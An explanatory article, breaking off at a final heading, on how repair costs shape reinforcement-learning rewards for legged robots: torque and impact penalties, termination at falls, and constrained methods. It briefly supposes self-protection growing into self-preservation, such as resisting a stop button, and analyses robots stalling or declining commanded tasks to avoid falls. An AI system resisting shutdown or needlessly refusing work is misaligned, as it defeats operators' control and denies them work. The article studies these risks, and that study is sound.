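# How the cost of robot hardware pushes training toward self-protective behaviour

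## What a broken robot costs and how robots are trained to move

Most legged robots walk on two legs (humanoids) or four (quadrupeds). Engineers now commonly teach them to move by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score for each one, and over many attempts shifts towards those that score well. The robots are fragile. They fall, strain their joints and walk into things, and repairs take money and time, so engineers design the training to discourage damage. The result is self-protection, which here means any behaviour that reduces damage to the robot's own hardware, regardless of what produced it.

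Self-protective behaviour is often harmless, but a robot that protects its own joints may still hurt the person next to it, and one that avoids every risk of falling may not get much work done. A more speculative worry is that self-protection could grow into self-preservation, a broader tendency to keep existing or operating, even against people's wishes. Judging these risks takes some knowledge of how the training works and what a breakage costs.

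### Learning to walk in a simulator

*Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for one humanoid, the Booster T1. The recipe trains a policy, the network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. The policy receives 47 numbers, called observations, fifty times a second. Three give the commanded speed (forward, sideways and turning), two mark the point in the stepping rhythm, six describe which way gravity pulls and how fast the body is rotating, and the other 36 give the position, speed and last command of each of twelve joints. None of them comes from a camera. The policy outputs an action, a set of twelve target joint angles, which a simple controller in the motor drivers converts into torque, or turning force.

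The simulator computes a reward after every action. For the T1, this is a weighted sum of 22 terms, five positive and seventeen negative. Matching the commanded speeds exactly earns 2.5 points per step. An alive bonus adds 0.025, a hundredth as much, for every step on which the robot has not fallen. The negative terms penalize leaning, jerky commands, high torque and collisions, among other things.

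Each training episode lasts at most 1,500 time steps, or 30 seconds. If the robot's body sinks too low or moves too fast, the episode ends early and the robot receives no further reward from it. This is called termination, and it usually means the robot fell.

The training does not maximise the reward of the moment. It maximises the expected total over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that 0.97 helped with plain walking and 0.99 with copying human motions such as dances. The gap looks trivial, but at fifty steps a second a reward one second away keeps 22% of its weight under the lower figure and 61% under the higher. Ten seconds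 away, less than 1% remains under either. Discounting of this kind shapes behaviour over the next few seconds, not over a robot's working life.

A second network, used only in training, estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the estimate and less likely if it turns out worse, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

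One robot would need a very long time to learn like this. A simulator on a graphics card runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, and Seo and colleagues used a single card to train walking policies for the T1 and Unitree's G1, another humanoid, in 15 minutes. The policy trained in simulation must then run on a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. To prepare for it, Wang and colleagues varied the mass, friction, joint stiffness and signal delay across the simulated T1s, and gave them random kicks and pushes. The real T1 then walked on grass, soil and a 10-degree slope with no further training, and when a 10 kg ball struck it, it regained a steady gait within a few steps.

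Policies do not always transfer this well from simulation to hardware. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, a T1 fetching boxes and opening doors succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation. On hardware, it succeeded 70% of the time at picking up a box, 50% at carrying one to another table and 75% at opening the door, over 20 trials each. Tripping was among the main causes of failure.

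### What breaks, and who pays

A single fall can break a full-size humanoid. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, let the 42 kg PM01 robot fall without padding. After one or two dynamic falls, such as a sideways slip, it had cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broken actuators, the motor-and-gearbox units that drive the joints. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, identify the hands and sensors as other weak points. The hands have delicate mechanisms that cannot withstand an impact, and the cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) can be worth thousands of dollars. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, estimate that actuators make up 50–70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

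Small research robots show more clearly how damage happens, because their builders break them on purpose and record what fails. In the drop tests in *Design of Q8bot* (2025), a miniature quadruped's frame held up better than its gearboxes, and the part that usually broke was one small gear. The gearboxes began to fail at a drop of 75 cm with the motors on, but only at 100 cm with them off. Robots also wear out without a hard fall. *The Open Ant* (2026) lists the failures of a four-legged robot for learning experiments, including scuffed foot tips, cracked leg housings, worn plastic gears and a leg that snapped during a training run, possibly because a screw was missing. Heat can also lead to falls. As the motors of the 3.5 kg humanoid in *ToddlerBot* (2025) warmed up, its behaviour drifted away from the conditions of its training and it fell more often.

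The price of a whole robot is a rough upper limit on the loss when one breaks. Unitree, the Chinese maker of several of the cheapest models, lists prices on its website. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* gives an approximate price for Unitree's larger H1, and Tech Brew's *Boston Dynamics Starts Selling Spot Robot for $74,500* (2020) gives the launch price of Spot, the American quadruped.

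| Robot | Kind | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | humanoid, about 27 kg | $4,900 | Unitree |
| Unitree G1 | humanoid, about 35 kg | from $13,500 | Unitree |
| Unitree H1 | humanoid, about 180 cm tall | about $90,000 | Dynamic Business |
| Unitree Go2 | quadruped | $2,800 | Unitree |
| Boston Dynamics Spot | quadruped, 43.5 kg | $74,500 (2020) | Tech Brew |

Laboratories need the EDU version of Unitree's G1, which is priced on request, because the $13,500 version does not allow "secondary development", roughly the freedom to run one's own control programs. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the G1's going price at $27,300 before tax, down from more than $50,000 within 12 to 18 months, with some deals well under $20,000. They also estimate a gross margin of 67%. On those figures, all the actuators in one G1 together cost Unitree about $4,500 to $6,300, though an owner is unlikely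 to get a spare at cost.

Owners mostly bear the loss themselves. Unitree's *Terms & Policies* exclude from free repair any damage from a fall on level ground, a collision with people or objects, or walking on very slippery surfaces. They also exclude damage that users' own programs cause in developer mode, such as by driving a motor into its joint limit. These exclusions cover much of what an untrained policy does. By contrast, the education package in Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* (2023), for a far more expensive robot, includes a year of free damage protection, replacement parts and quick repair, except after improper use.

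Repair bills for large humanoids are hard to find. Unitree charges for inspection, parts, testing, labour and transport case by case. Dynamic Business reported that after an H1 thrashed about during a test and wrecked equipment, its handler asked viewers to share the video to help pay for repairs, but the report gave no sum. The firmest figures are repair times for small robots. The robot in *ToddlerBot* survived up to seven falls before breaking, and repairing it took 21 minutes of 3D printing and 14 minutes of assembly. The Q8bot's builders replaced a failed motor in under two minutes.

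*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) points out that a person can sacrifice an arm to save the head, but a commercial robot has to stop work and wait for repair if any part breaks. Robots with a low purchase price can also be hard to repair. For *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?*, iFixit took the quadruped apart and found a crack across its neck from the testers' own trials on stairs. The testers had hoped to order parts directly, but found a contact form instead. The hip was better designed, with a plastic collar that breaks before the expensive metal parts or motors do.

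### Where the cost enters training

The simplest way to protect fragile hardware is to train in simulation, where a fall takes only a moment of computing. Wang and colleagues say policies usually learn this way because real-world training is costly and risky. Meng and colleagues generated 81,920 simulated runs that ended in falls to train their fall predictor and protective policy. At the PM01's rate of one or two falls per breakdown, collecting the same data with an unpadded robot would have required at least 40,000 repairs.

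A simulated robot does not break, so nothing in the simulation discourages a movement that would wreck a real one. When Shi and colleagues rewarded a simulated G1 for bracing with its arms, it learned to ram them straight into the ground, which would probably have broken the physical robot's joints. Engineers therefore have to add penalties by hand for movements that would damage a real robot.

Training discourages damage partly through damage penalties, which are negative reward terms for things that wear or break hardware, such as high torque or impact. *SafeFall* explicitly bases its penalty for hitting a body part on what that part costs to replace and how much the robot needs it. In other work the link to cost is looser. Wang and colleagues describe the T1's penalties as controls on posture and energy use and as general smoothing, though a torque penalty protects the motors even if it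 was not added for that purpose. Training can also end the episode when the robot falls. This takes away all the reward the robot could still have earned, which discourages falling even if no term in the reward mentions it.

Cost also limits practice on real robots. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid learns on a treadmill while a robot arm holds it up from above. The arm gives less support as training goes on, and when the humanoid tips too far or pulls too hard, the system stops and the arm lifts it back to the start. The dissertation on the T1 describes further training on the robot itself as difficult because its learning method needs a great many trial runs, and collecting them on a balancing humanoid would be slow and a safety problem. It lists alternatives that could learn from small amounts of hardware data. In its experiments with a different humanoid, Agility Robotics' Digit,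 two of the five controllers were never tested outdoors because they had behaved unsafely inside.

A small experiment with a six-motor tabletop arm shows how little a robot may do to limit costs that its program leaves out. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) left the arm to practise moving a cube into a tray and back. Failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds of movement in the first session. Near the end, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it, and the scheduling program selected the same attempt again. It would have kept doing so, at 48 seconds a try, because its decision rule had no cost term. Telrandhe and Sharma propose a scheduler that subtracts weighted costs for time, joint travel and human help from the benefit of practice. They have replayed a rule of that kind on their logs, where it made sensible choices, but have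 not yet run the scheduler on the arm.

### Three things "self-protective" can mean

Shi and colleagues call their falling policy self-protective, meaning that it reduces the forces on the robot's body. The same word could describe a robot that stops short of a staircase or one that resists being switched off, but evidence for one of these behaviours is not evidence for the others.

A robot that moves gently uses lower torque, makes softer contact and has fewer collisions, all of which can be measured with instruments. A penalty on torque can be enough to produce this behaviour, even if the robot has no representation of its own future.

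A robot declines a risky command when it does less than a person asked because the full task might end in a fall. To show this, an experimenter has to give a command that the robot is physically able to carry out, and find that it complies less often as training penalises falls more heavily. Low torque readings are not enough evidence, because a robot may follow every command or stop at the top of a slope whether it walks softly or stamps its feet.

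Saying that a robot tries to stay in operation is a much stronger claim, and the only one of the three that amounts to self-preservation. The clearest test is a situation with no risk of damage, such as someone reaching for the stop button while the robot is sitting on the floor. If the robot resisted, protecting its hardware would not explain why. Protecting hardware can even require a robot to stop what it is doing. When the predictor in *SafeFall* detects that a fall is unavoidable, the protective policy takes over from the walking controller and brings the robot down in the least damaging way.

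The T1's walking policy is unlikely to show this kind of self-protective behaviour. None of its 47 inputs represents an off switch, and it can detect a person only as a push. This is weak evidence about a robot with cameras and a planning system on top of its walking policy, which would need separate tests.

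## Penalties for torque, jerks and collisions

Most damage penalties follow one pattern. At every step, the simulator measures a quantity that rises with rough movement, usually squares it, multiplies it by a small weight and subtracts the result from the reward. Engineers also add penalties for reasons that have little to do with breakage, such as saving battery power, and the formulas often look the same.

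### Six common terms

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, list every reward formula and weight for seven robots: two versions of the ANYmal quadruped, three small Unitree quadrupeds and the Unitree humanoids H1 and G1. They reused these rewards unchanged from work with a different learning algorithm, so the weights are a fair sample of common practice. For comparison, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, trained a 90 cm humanoid to climb and vault over obstacles, and Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, trained a Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back to keep working after a leg motor fails.

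| Term | Penalised quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Στ², the squared torque of each joint, added up | 1 × 10⁻⁵ (ANYmal), 2 × 10⁻⁴ (Unitree quadrupeds), 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ (G1): Sabatini and colleagues; 1 × 10⁻⁴: Zhong and colleagues |
| Joint acceleration | Σq̈², where q̈ is a joint's acceleration | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (quadrupeds), 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ (humanoids): Sabatini and colleagues |
| Action rate | Σ(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)², the change in each command since the last step | 0.01 (quadrupeds), 0.005 (humanoids): Sabatini and colleagues; 0.1: Chen and colleagues |
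| Joint limits | angle by which joints pass a soft limit | 1 (humanoids): Sabatini and colleagues |
| Undesired contact | number of contacts on the wrong body parts | 1 (ANYmal): Sabatini and colleagues; 2: Chen and colleagues; 5: Zhong and colleagues |
| Foot impact | foot acceleration above 30 m/s² | 0.01: Chen and colleagues |

Some of the weights are tiny because the quantities they multiply are large. Suppose each of the twelve motors in a small Unitree quadruped exerts 10 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. The squared torques add up to 1,200 and the penalty is 0.24 points, while the maximum reward for matching the commanded speed and turn is 2.25. If all twelve joints accelerated at 100 rad/s², the penalty would be only 0.03.

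Squaring the torque also encourages the policy to spread effort across joints and avoid peaks, because one joint carrying 20 Nm incurs twice the penalty of two joints carrying 10 Nm each.

The action-rate penalty applies to the command itself, even if the joint has not yet responded. It discourages a policy from sending two very different target angles a fiftieth of a second apart.

Joint-limit penalties begin before the joint reaches its mechanical stop. Chen and colleagues subtract 10 points for each joint that is close to its limit and still moving towards it, which is a cruder and harsher penalty than the one in the table.

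The contact penalty usually exempts the feet. In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024) sent a quadruped with a wheel on each leg through Zurich and Seville, and exempted the wheels. Such a penalty is the same for hitting a person as for hitting a wall, and a foot that lands on someone's toes incurs no penalty. Lee and colleagues instead kept their robot away from pedestrians with a camera that detected people up to 20 m away and software that added a safety margin around each person in the robot's terrain map.

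Foot-impact penalties come in a simple and a more elaborate form. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, squared the acceleration of each ANYmal foot and penalised all of it. Chen and colleagues penalise only the excess above 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of free fall, and let the penalty fade gradually:

Eₜ = e^(−Δt/0.06) · Eₜ₋₁ + excess at step t, summed over both feet

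Here E is the penalised quantity and Δt is the length of a time step in seconds. At fifty time steps a second, 72% of E carries over from each step to the next. If one foot hits the ground at 80 m/s² for a single time step, the robot loses 0.5 points at once and about 1.8 in total, nearly as much as it earns from one time step of perfect speed tracking. Chen and colleagues say this leads the policy to slow each foot before contact and to plan where it lands.

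### Which terms are about damage

Lee and colleagues give reasons for most of their penalties, but cite damage only for the torque penalty, which is meant to protect the joint motors and save energy. One formula can serve both purposes because torque is proportional to electric current, and the heat a motor loses rises with the square of the current. They penalise joint speed and acceleration to avoid vibration, and changes in the target angles to make movement smoother. Their limit on the knee stops it from bending the wrong way.

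Other projects also have mixed reasons for their penalties. Rudin and colleagues penalise foot acceleration because hard impacts are noisy and could damage the motors and structure. Zhong and colleagues penalise the power of the arm's motors to reduce wear, but they apply the same formula to the legs to make walking efficient. Chen and colleagues use their foot penalty to encourage softer, more deliberate steps and do not present it as protection for the hardware.

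Some penalties mainly help the policy transfer from simulation to a real robot. An idealised motor in a simulator can follow a command that reverses at every step, but a real one lags and shakes, so a policy that relies on such commands may work only in simulation.

Damage or wear is a stated reason for only a minority of terms, mainly those on torque, motor power and foot impact. Terms added for other reasons can still protect the hardware, as the T1's torque penalty can.

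The weights, though, do not follow repair costs. In the rewards that Sabatini and colleagues used, the small Unitree quadrupeds, which include the $2,800 Go2, have the largest torque weight. The G1's torque weight is over a thousand times smaller, and the H1, at about $90,000, has no torque penalty. Bigger robots produce bigger torques, but too little to offset the smaller weight. Even with 50 Nm in each of its twelve leg joints, a G1 would lose less than 0.005 points, out of 3 available for tracking. Engineers seem to choose these weights to get the walk they want. The falling policy from *SafeFall* does use weights based on the price of parts.

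A penalty on joints can also influence where a robot goes. Lee and colleagues built a robot with wheeled legs and two policies, one that moves the joints and one that chooses speed and direction. They trained the second on a reward for reaching waypoints plus the first policy's reward, including its penalties, scaled to a similar size. The robot learned to roll over flat ground and to step only where the ground was uneven. The average squared torque in its leg joints was 16% lower than in an ordinary ANYmal's, although it was heavier and about three times as fast. Much of that reduction must come from having wheels, but the penalties favoured using them.

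### The soccer robots' knee gears

Google DeepMind added a new penalty because its robots were breaking parts. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran et al., 2023) describes training the Robotis OP3, a humanoid 51 cm tall that weighs 3.5 kg, to play one-against-one soccer. The policies were trained in simulation and ran on the real robots without further training. Under some policies, the robots walked and kicked so forcefully that the impact of their feet on the ground and ball broke gears in their knees.

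Haarnoja and colleagues responded by penalising only peaks in knee torque above 5 Nm. Their simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 Nm, so a hard impact could reach the threshold, but a motor working at full strength could not do so by itself. In the reward table in their supplement, however, the term is the size of the knee torque, with no threshold. They also added a small reward for an upright posture, because policies that leaned forward to walk faster often fell over on the real robot.

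The penalty was small compared with the rewards for playing well. A goal earned 1,000 points, and moving forward earned 0.1 points per step for each metre per second of speed. Each newton-metre of penalised torque subtracted 0.01 points. At the trained robot's walking speed of 0.57 m/s, about 6 Nm of penalised torque would cancel one step's reward for moving forward, but the penalty for a single kick could not plausibly cancel the reward for a goal. Haarnoja and colleagues found the weights through an extensive search.

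They report that with both terms, the policies "rarely broke knee gears" and still scored and defended well, but they do not say how many gears broke before or after. They also added bumpers to the torso, fitted new forearms and hip joints that spread the load more evenly, and covered the pitch with rubber tiles. The tiles may have softened footfalls, but none of these changes would obviously protect a knee from a kick, so the penalty is probably a large part of why the gears rarely broke. The robots still needed regular maintenance, and their performance degraded quickly as hip joints worked loose and position sensors drifted.

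The robots still moved fast. They walked at 0.57 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s for the scripted controller available for the OP3, turned four times as fast, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. From a standing start they kicked the ball at 2.0 m/s, about as fast as the scripted controller did, and with a run-up they kicked it at 2.8 m/s. They were less steady when turning, falling in 3 of 13 trials, while the robot did not fall in any of 10 trials with the scripted controller.

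These figures do not measure how much the penalty reduced speed or skill, because Haarnoja and colleagues did not train the same policy without it. They tested removing only the two reward terms for speed, because they considered the others necessary for transfer or for defining the task. The case does show that a robot can still play quickly and forcefully when the penalty targets the loads that break a part.

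### When saving effort beats obeying the command

A penalty on all effort, with no threshold, competes with the command at every step. To see how, suppose an operator tells a robot to walk at 1 m/s, and its reward at speed v is

exp(−(v − 1)² / 0.25) − k · v²

The first part has the same form and width as the speed-tracking reward that Sabatini and colleagues use, with a maximum of 1. The second part assumes that effort grows with the square of speed, and k sets how heavily training penalises it. At the best speed, going slightly faster would gain exactly as much in tracking as it lost in effort, which gives

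4(1 − v) · exp(−4(1 − v)²) = k · v

For some values of k this equation has more than one solution, and the best speed is the one with the highest reward.

| Penalty k | Best speed | Reward at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 m/s | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 m/s | 0.22 |
| 1.39 | 0.61 m/s | 0.027 |
| 1.40 | 0.10 m/s | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.05 m/s | 0.022 |

As the penalty increases, the robot slows down gradually until k reaches 1.39. A tiny further increase then drops the best speed from 0.61 to 0.10 m/s. This happens because the tracking reward is bell-shaped and nearly flat far from the commanded speed. A robot that stands still gets 0.018 points. Once a proper walk scores barely more than that after the effort penalty, moving very slowly scores higher, and speeds in between score lower than either.

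Training can also get stuck before that point. For k between about 1.24 and 1.47, the reward has two peaks, one at a walk and one near a standstill. A learning algorithm improves a policy in small steps, so it may settle on the lower peak. At k = 1.3, a policy that starts near a standstill might never learn to walk, even though walking would give more than twice the reward.

Common torque weights seem to be well short of this. In the earlier illustration, 10 Nm in each motor of a small quadruped subtracted 0.24 points from the reward, and exact speed tracking earned 1.5. If walking at 1 m/s caused all of that torque, k would be 0.16 and the best speed 0.96 m/s. A real robot also needs torque to stand, so walking adds less to the penalty than this assumes, but other penalties would add to the total.

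Chen and colleagues encountered a similar standstill, though in their case the risk of a fall discouraged movement. Policies tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams, and never got across with the bell-shaped tracking reward alone. The researchers added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command, worth 1.5 points against 2 for exact tracking. The robot could then slow down for an obstacle and keep the bonus, but it would lose the bonus if it stopped. In the worked example, a bonus of the same relative size would keep the best speed at 0.3 m/s or more until k reached about 9.7.

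Self-protection does not always reduce task success, since a robot that has fallen cannot reach anything. On Zhong and colleagues' quadruped, the arm's controller can command the body to tilt, and an added module adjusts those commands when tilting would put weight on a failed leg. In simulations where one leg motor had failed completely, the module raised the average share of trials without a fall from 70.3% to 80.8% and increased the space within the arm's reach from 0.59 to 0.66 cubic metres. With a milder fault in a rear hip, the module did not improve safety and slightly reduced the arm's reach.

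The clearest drawback appeared in the hardest test on the real robot, which had to lift an object from the floor onto a 90 cm table with one joint locked. The robot stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials but placed the object in only 9. Zhong and colleagues say the module restricted the steep upward tilt the task needed. The module limits posture directly, not through a reward penalty, so these results don't measure the effect of a heavier torque penalty.

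### Paying for arrival instead of speed

Rudin and colleagues reduced the competition between effort and task by changing when the robot earns its task reward. Their policy receives a target position 1 to 5 m away and the time left to reach it, with no commanded speed. Each episode lasts six seconds. The task reward is zero for the first five, and during the last second it is

1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. Penalties on torque, joint acceleration, abrupt commands, collisions and foot acceleration apply throughout.

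Suppose the target is 4 m away and the effort penalty is k · v² per second, as in the worked example. Walking at a steady 0.8 m/s takes five seconds and incurs a penalty of 3.2k, while walking at 1 m/s takes four seconds and incurs 4k. Both walks get the robot to the target on time and earn the same task reward, so the slower one is better overall. With speed tracking, a robot that slowed down to save effort would lose task reward at every step. Even with a reward for arriving, the best policy would again be to stay put if the effort penalty for the whole trip exceeded that reward.

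Giving the task reward late in the episode also caused new problems. Discounting makes distant penalties count for less, so the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. Rudin and colleagues had to add a penalty for standing still more than half a metre from the target. The task reward also had to last long enough for the robot to stop in a stable position, because otherwise the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. Training became less reliable too, and changing the random seed could make a run fail.

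Rudin and colleagues then compared three ways of rewarding an ANYmal policy in simulation. The table gives the hardest terrain each policy crossed in at least 95% of trials.

| Terrain | Speed tracking | Position, paid at every step | Position, paid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (height of a step) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
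| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The large gains over speed tracking come partly from ending the competition with the penalties and partly from letting the robot vary its speed. A robot that must hold a steady 1 m/s cannot slow down before a gap and then leap, however small the torque penalty. Comparing the two position rewards is more informative, because both leave the robot free to vary its speed. Rewarding position at every step favours arriving as soon as possible, so the robot again loses reward by moving gently. Compared with that version, giving the reward at the end doubled the height of the stairs the robot could climb and nearly doubled the width of the gaps it could cross. However, Rudin and colleagues did not tune the every-step version, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They report that, on the real quadruped, the new policies crossed terrain that had not been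 possible before and used a more energy-efficient gait.

Speed tracking is still common. Sabatini and colleagues used it for all seven of their robots in 2026, and Chen and colleagues could not base a reward on their humanoid's position because it does not keep track of how far it has travelled.

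## Ending the episode at a fall: how staying upright acquires value

Ending the episode when the robot falls discourages falling without a separate reward term, unlike the penalties on torque and impact. The strength of this effect depends on how much more reward the robot could have collected if the episode had continued.

### The price of a fall

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it stays up, and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying up is then worth

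1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Suppose the robot could also jump over a gap for a single bonus of 5 points, with probability p of falling. Attempting the jump is worth (1 − p) × 105 points on average, which exceeds the 100 from not jumping only if p is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. Under the best policy, the robot therefore avoids a jump that succeeds 19 times out of 20, even though the reward contains no term for falling.

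More generally, the manoeuvre is worth attempting if

p < B / (V + B + F)

where B is the bonus, V the value of staying up and F any explicit penalty for a fall. The table keeps the bonus at 5.

| Discount factor | Value of staying up | Fall penalty | Highest acceptable chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | none | 13% |
| 0.99 | 100 | none | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 2.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | none | 0.5% |

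A trained policy does not do this sum, but training pushes it in the same direction.

The discount factor strongly affects the acceptable risk of a fall, although engineers often choose it for other reasons. In this example, raising it from 0.97 to 0.99, the two values Seo and colleagues used, cuts the acceptable risk by almost two thirds. Doubling the reward for every step would roughly halve the acceptable risk, because a fall would forfeit twice as much future reward.

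Ending the episode at a fall can be enough by itself to make staying upright valuable. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained an ANYmal quadruped with nine reward terms, none of which is an alive bonus or a fall penalty. Training resets a robot when its body touches the ground. Perfect tracking earns 1.5 points per second, so with a discount factor of 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a robot that falls loses about 3 points of discounted future reward. In simulation, the trained robot climbed stairs with 20 cm steps almost every time without its body touching them.

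Episodes in that recipe also end after 20 seconds, even if the robot is walking well. The policy's inputs don't include the elapsed time, so if training treated a time-out like a fall, rewards would seem to stop at random even when the robot was walking well. Rudin and colleagues therefore credit the robot at a time-out with the reward it would be expected to earn if the episode continued. This raised total reward by about 10–20%.

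### When falling pays

The same arithmetic can make falling the better choice. If penalties outweigh the task reward so that the average step is worth −0.5, staying upright is worth −50 at a discount factor of 0.99. Falling at once is worth 0, so it scores higher unless there is a fall penalty greater than 50.

The risk that a policy learns to end episodes quickly is greatest early in training. An untrained policy flails, so it incurs penalties for torque and abrupt commands and earns little reward for tracking. If it learns to cut each episode short, it may never practise long enough to discover a walk that would have earned a positive reward.

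Engineers can add an alive bonus or a fall penalty to prevent this, and the two are closer than they look. If a robot falls after T steps, an alive bonus of c per step adds up to

c / (1 − γ) − γᵀ · c / (1 − γ)

The first part is the same whatever the robot does, so it cannot influence behaviour. The second is a penalty of c / (1 − γ), discounted according to when the fall happens. At a discount factor of 0.99, an alive bonus of 0.5 per step therefore favours the same behaviour as a fall penalty of 50. However, the bonus gives feedback at every step, which may make training easier.

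Some alive bonuses are too small to matter much. The Booster T1's bonus of 0.025 would equal a fall penalty of 2.5 at this discount factor, while the tracking reward lost in a fall could be worth 250, so almost all of the robot's incentive to stay up comes from termination.

A third remedy is to clip the reward, setting any step with a negative total to zero. Continuing is then never worth less than zero, so falling is never the better option. However, clipping also caps the damage penalties, which weakens them when the movement is roughest. If a step earns 1 point for tracking, an impact penalty of 20 points leaves the same reward, zero, as a penalty of 1 point.

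### Hesitation at a gap

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, used an explicit fall penalty to train an ANYmal and a Fourier GR-1 humanoid to cross beams, gaps and stepping stones. The robot loses 200 points if an episode ends early because its torso collides with something or tilts badly. Perfect tracking earns 8 points per step (5 for speed and 3 for turning), so the penalty equals the reward for 25 such steps.

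In simulation, the ANYmal hesitated at gaps when the commanded speed was low. He et al. do not explain why, but their reward function may be one reason. The reward for matching the commanded speed falls so gradually with error that a robot told to walk at 0.3 m/s keeps 91% of it by standing still. At 1.5 m/s it would keep only 11%. If the robot tracks its commanded speed perfectly after a successful crossing and the discount factor is 0.99, crossing at the 0.3 m/s command earns more expected reward than waiting only if the chance of a fall is below 4.3%. At the 1.5 m/s command, the limit is 45%. An older controller that follows footholds from a separate planner hesitated at the same gaps, so the reward may not be the whole explanation.

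The tests count a robot as "stuck" if it neither falls nor leaves its patch of terrain. This category helps measure caution, because a motionless robot would have a perfect record if the tests counted only falls.

Termination can also be less strict. When Chen and colleagues trained their parkour humanoid, a tilt of more than 63° ended the episode with a probability of only 1% per step, which gave the robot an average of 100 steps, or two seconds, to recover. In the example with 1 point per step, a robot that stayed tilted could still expect about 50 points instead of none, so a stumble loses much less reward than it would under immediate termination.

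The rules on impacts are stricter. A force above 1 newton on the torso or a body acceleration above 40 m/s² ends the episode immediately. However, at any time a random 10% of the simulated robots are exempt from both rules, so the policy gets practice at continuing after an impact.

### Hard limits

A policy penalised for exceeding a motor's torque limit will still exceed it if doing so earns enough task reward. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises reward while capping another quantity, such as the expected number of steps above the limit.

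Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, argue that caps are also easier to set. A penalty weight has no physical meaning, and tuning ten or more of them often takes several months, while a joint limit is already listed in the robot's description file. They trained six quadrupeds and one two-legged robot with three reward terms and had to tune only one weight.

The algorithms differ in how they enforce a cap. Lagrangian methods use a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds the cap and falls once it complies. Kim and colleagues say these methods are often unstable in training. Their own method uses a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches the cap. An untrained policy would exceed the final caps, so they adjust the caps to its current performance and guide it towards the final values.

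Termination can serve as a limit too. In the method of Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", a policy that breaks a limit loses a fraction δ of all its reward from that step on, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. The simulated robot keeps moving. The fraction grows with the size of the violation:

δ = p · (violation / largest recent violation)

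The ratio cannot exceed 1, and if a robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. For collisions of the body or knees and for foot forces above 50 newtons, p is 1, so the worst violations remove all future reward. For most other limits, including 3 Nm of torque per joint, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In the example with 1 point per step, once p reaches 0.25, a single torque violation of the largest size would remove about 25 of the 100 points, and repeating it at every step would leave about 3.

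The method needs rewards that are never negative. Otherwise, a robot whose future rewards would add up to less than zero could improve its total by breaking a limit, just as it could by falling.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested several versions in simulation on Solo-12, a light quadruped, walking on flat ground.

| Method | Total reward | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | n/a |
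| CaT with p = 1 for every limit | 0 | n/a |
| N-P3O, an existing constrained method | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The two strict versions learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot breaks some limit at every step and so never receives a reward it could learn from. Milder termination let the robot make mistakes and learn from them, and the robot ended up obeying the torque limit far more closely than it did under the existing method.

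On the real Solo-12, the standard version, which rewarded speed tracking, often would not climb stairs sideways, where its terrain map gave less visibility. A second version made tracking a limit as well, so missing the commanded speed by more than 0.2 m/s also reduced future reward. Each success rate below comes from 40 attempts.

| Obstacle | Tracking as a reward | Tracking as a limit |
|---|---|---|
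| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 85% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 85% |

Success on the sideways stairs doubled once standing still also counted as a violation, but the robot strained its motors more. The share of time on those stairs with a joint above its torque limit rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the second version explored riskier movements to keep up with the command.

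### A collision penalty and its effect on speed

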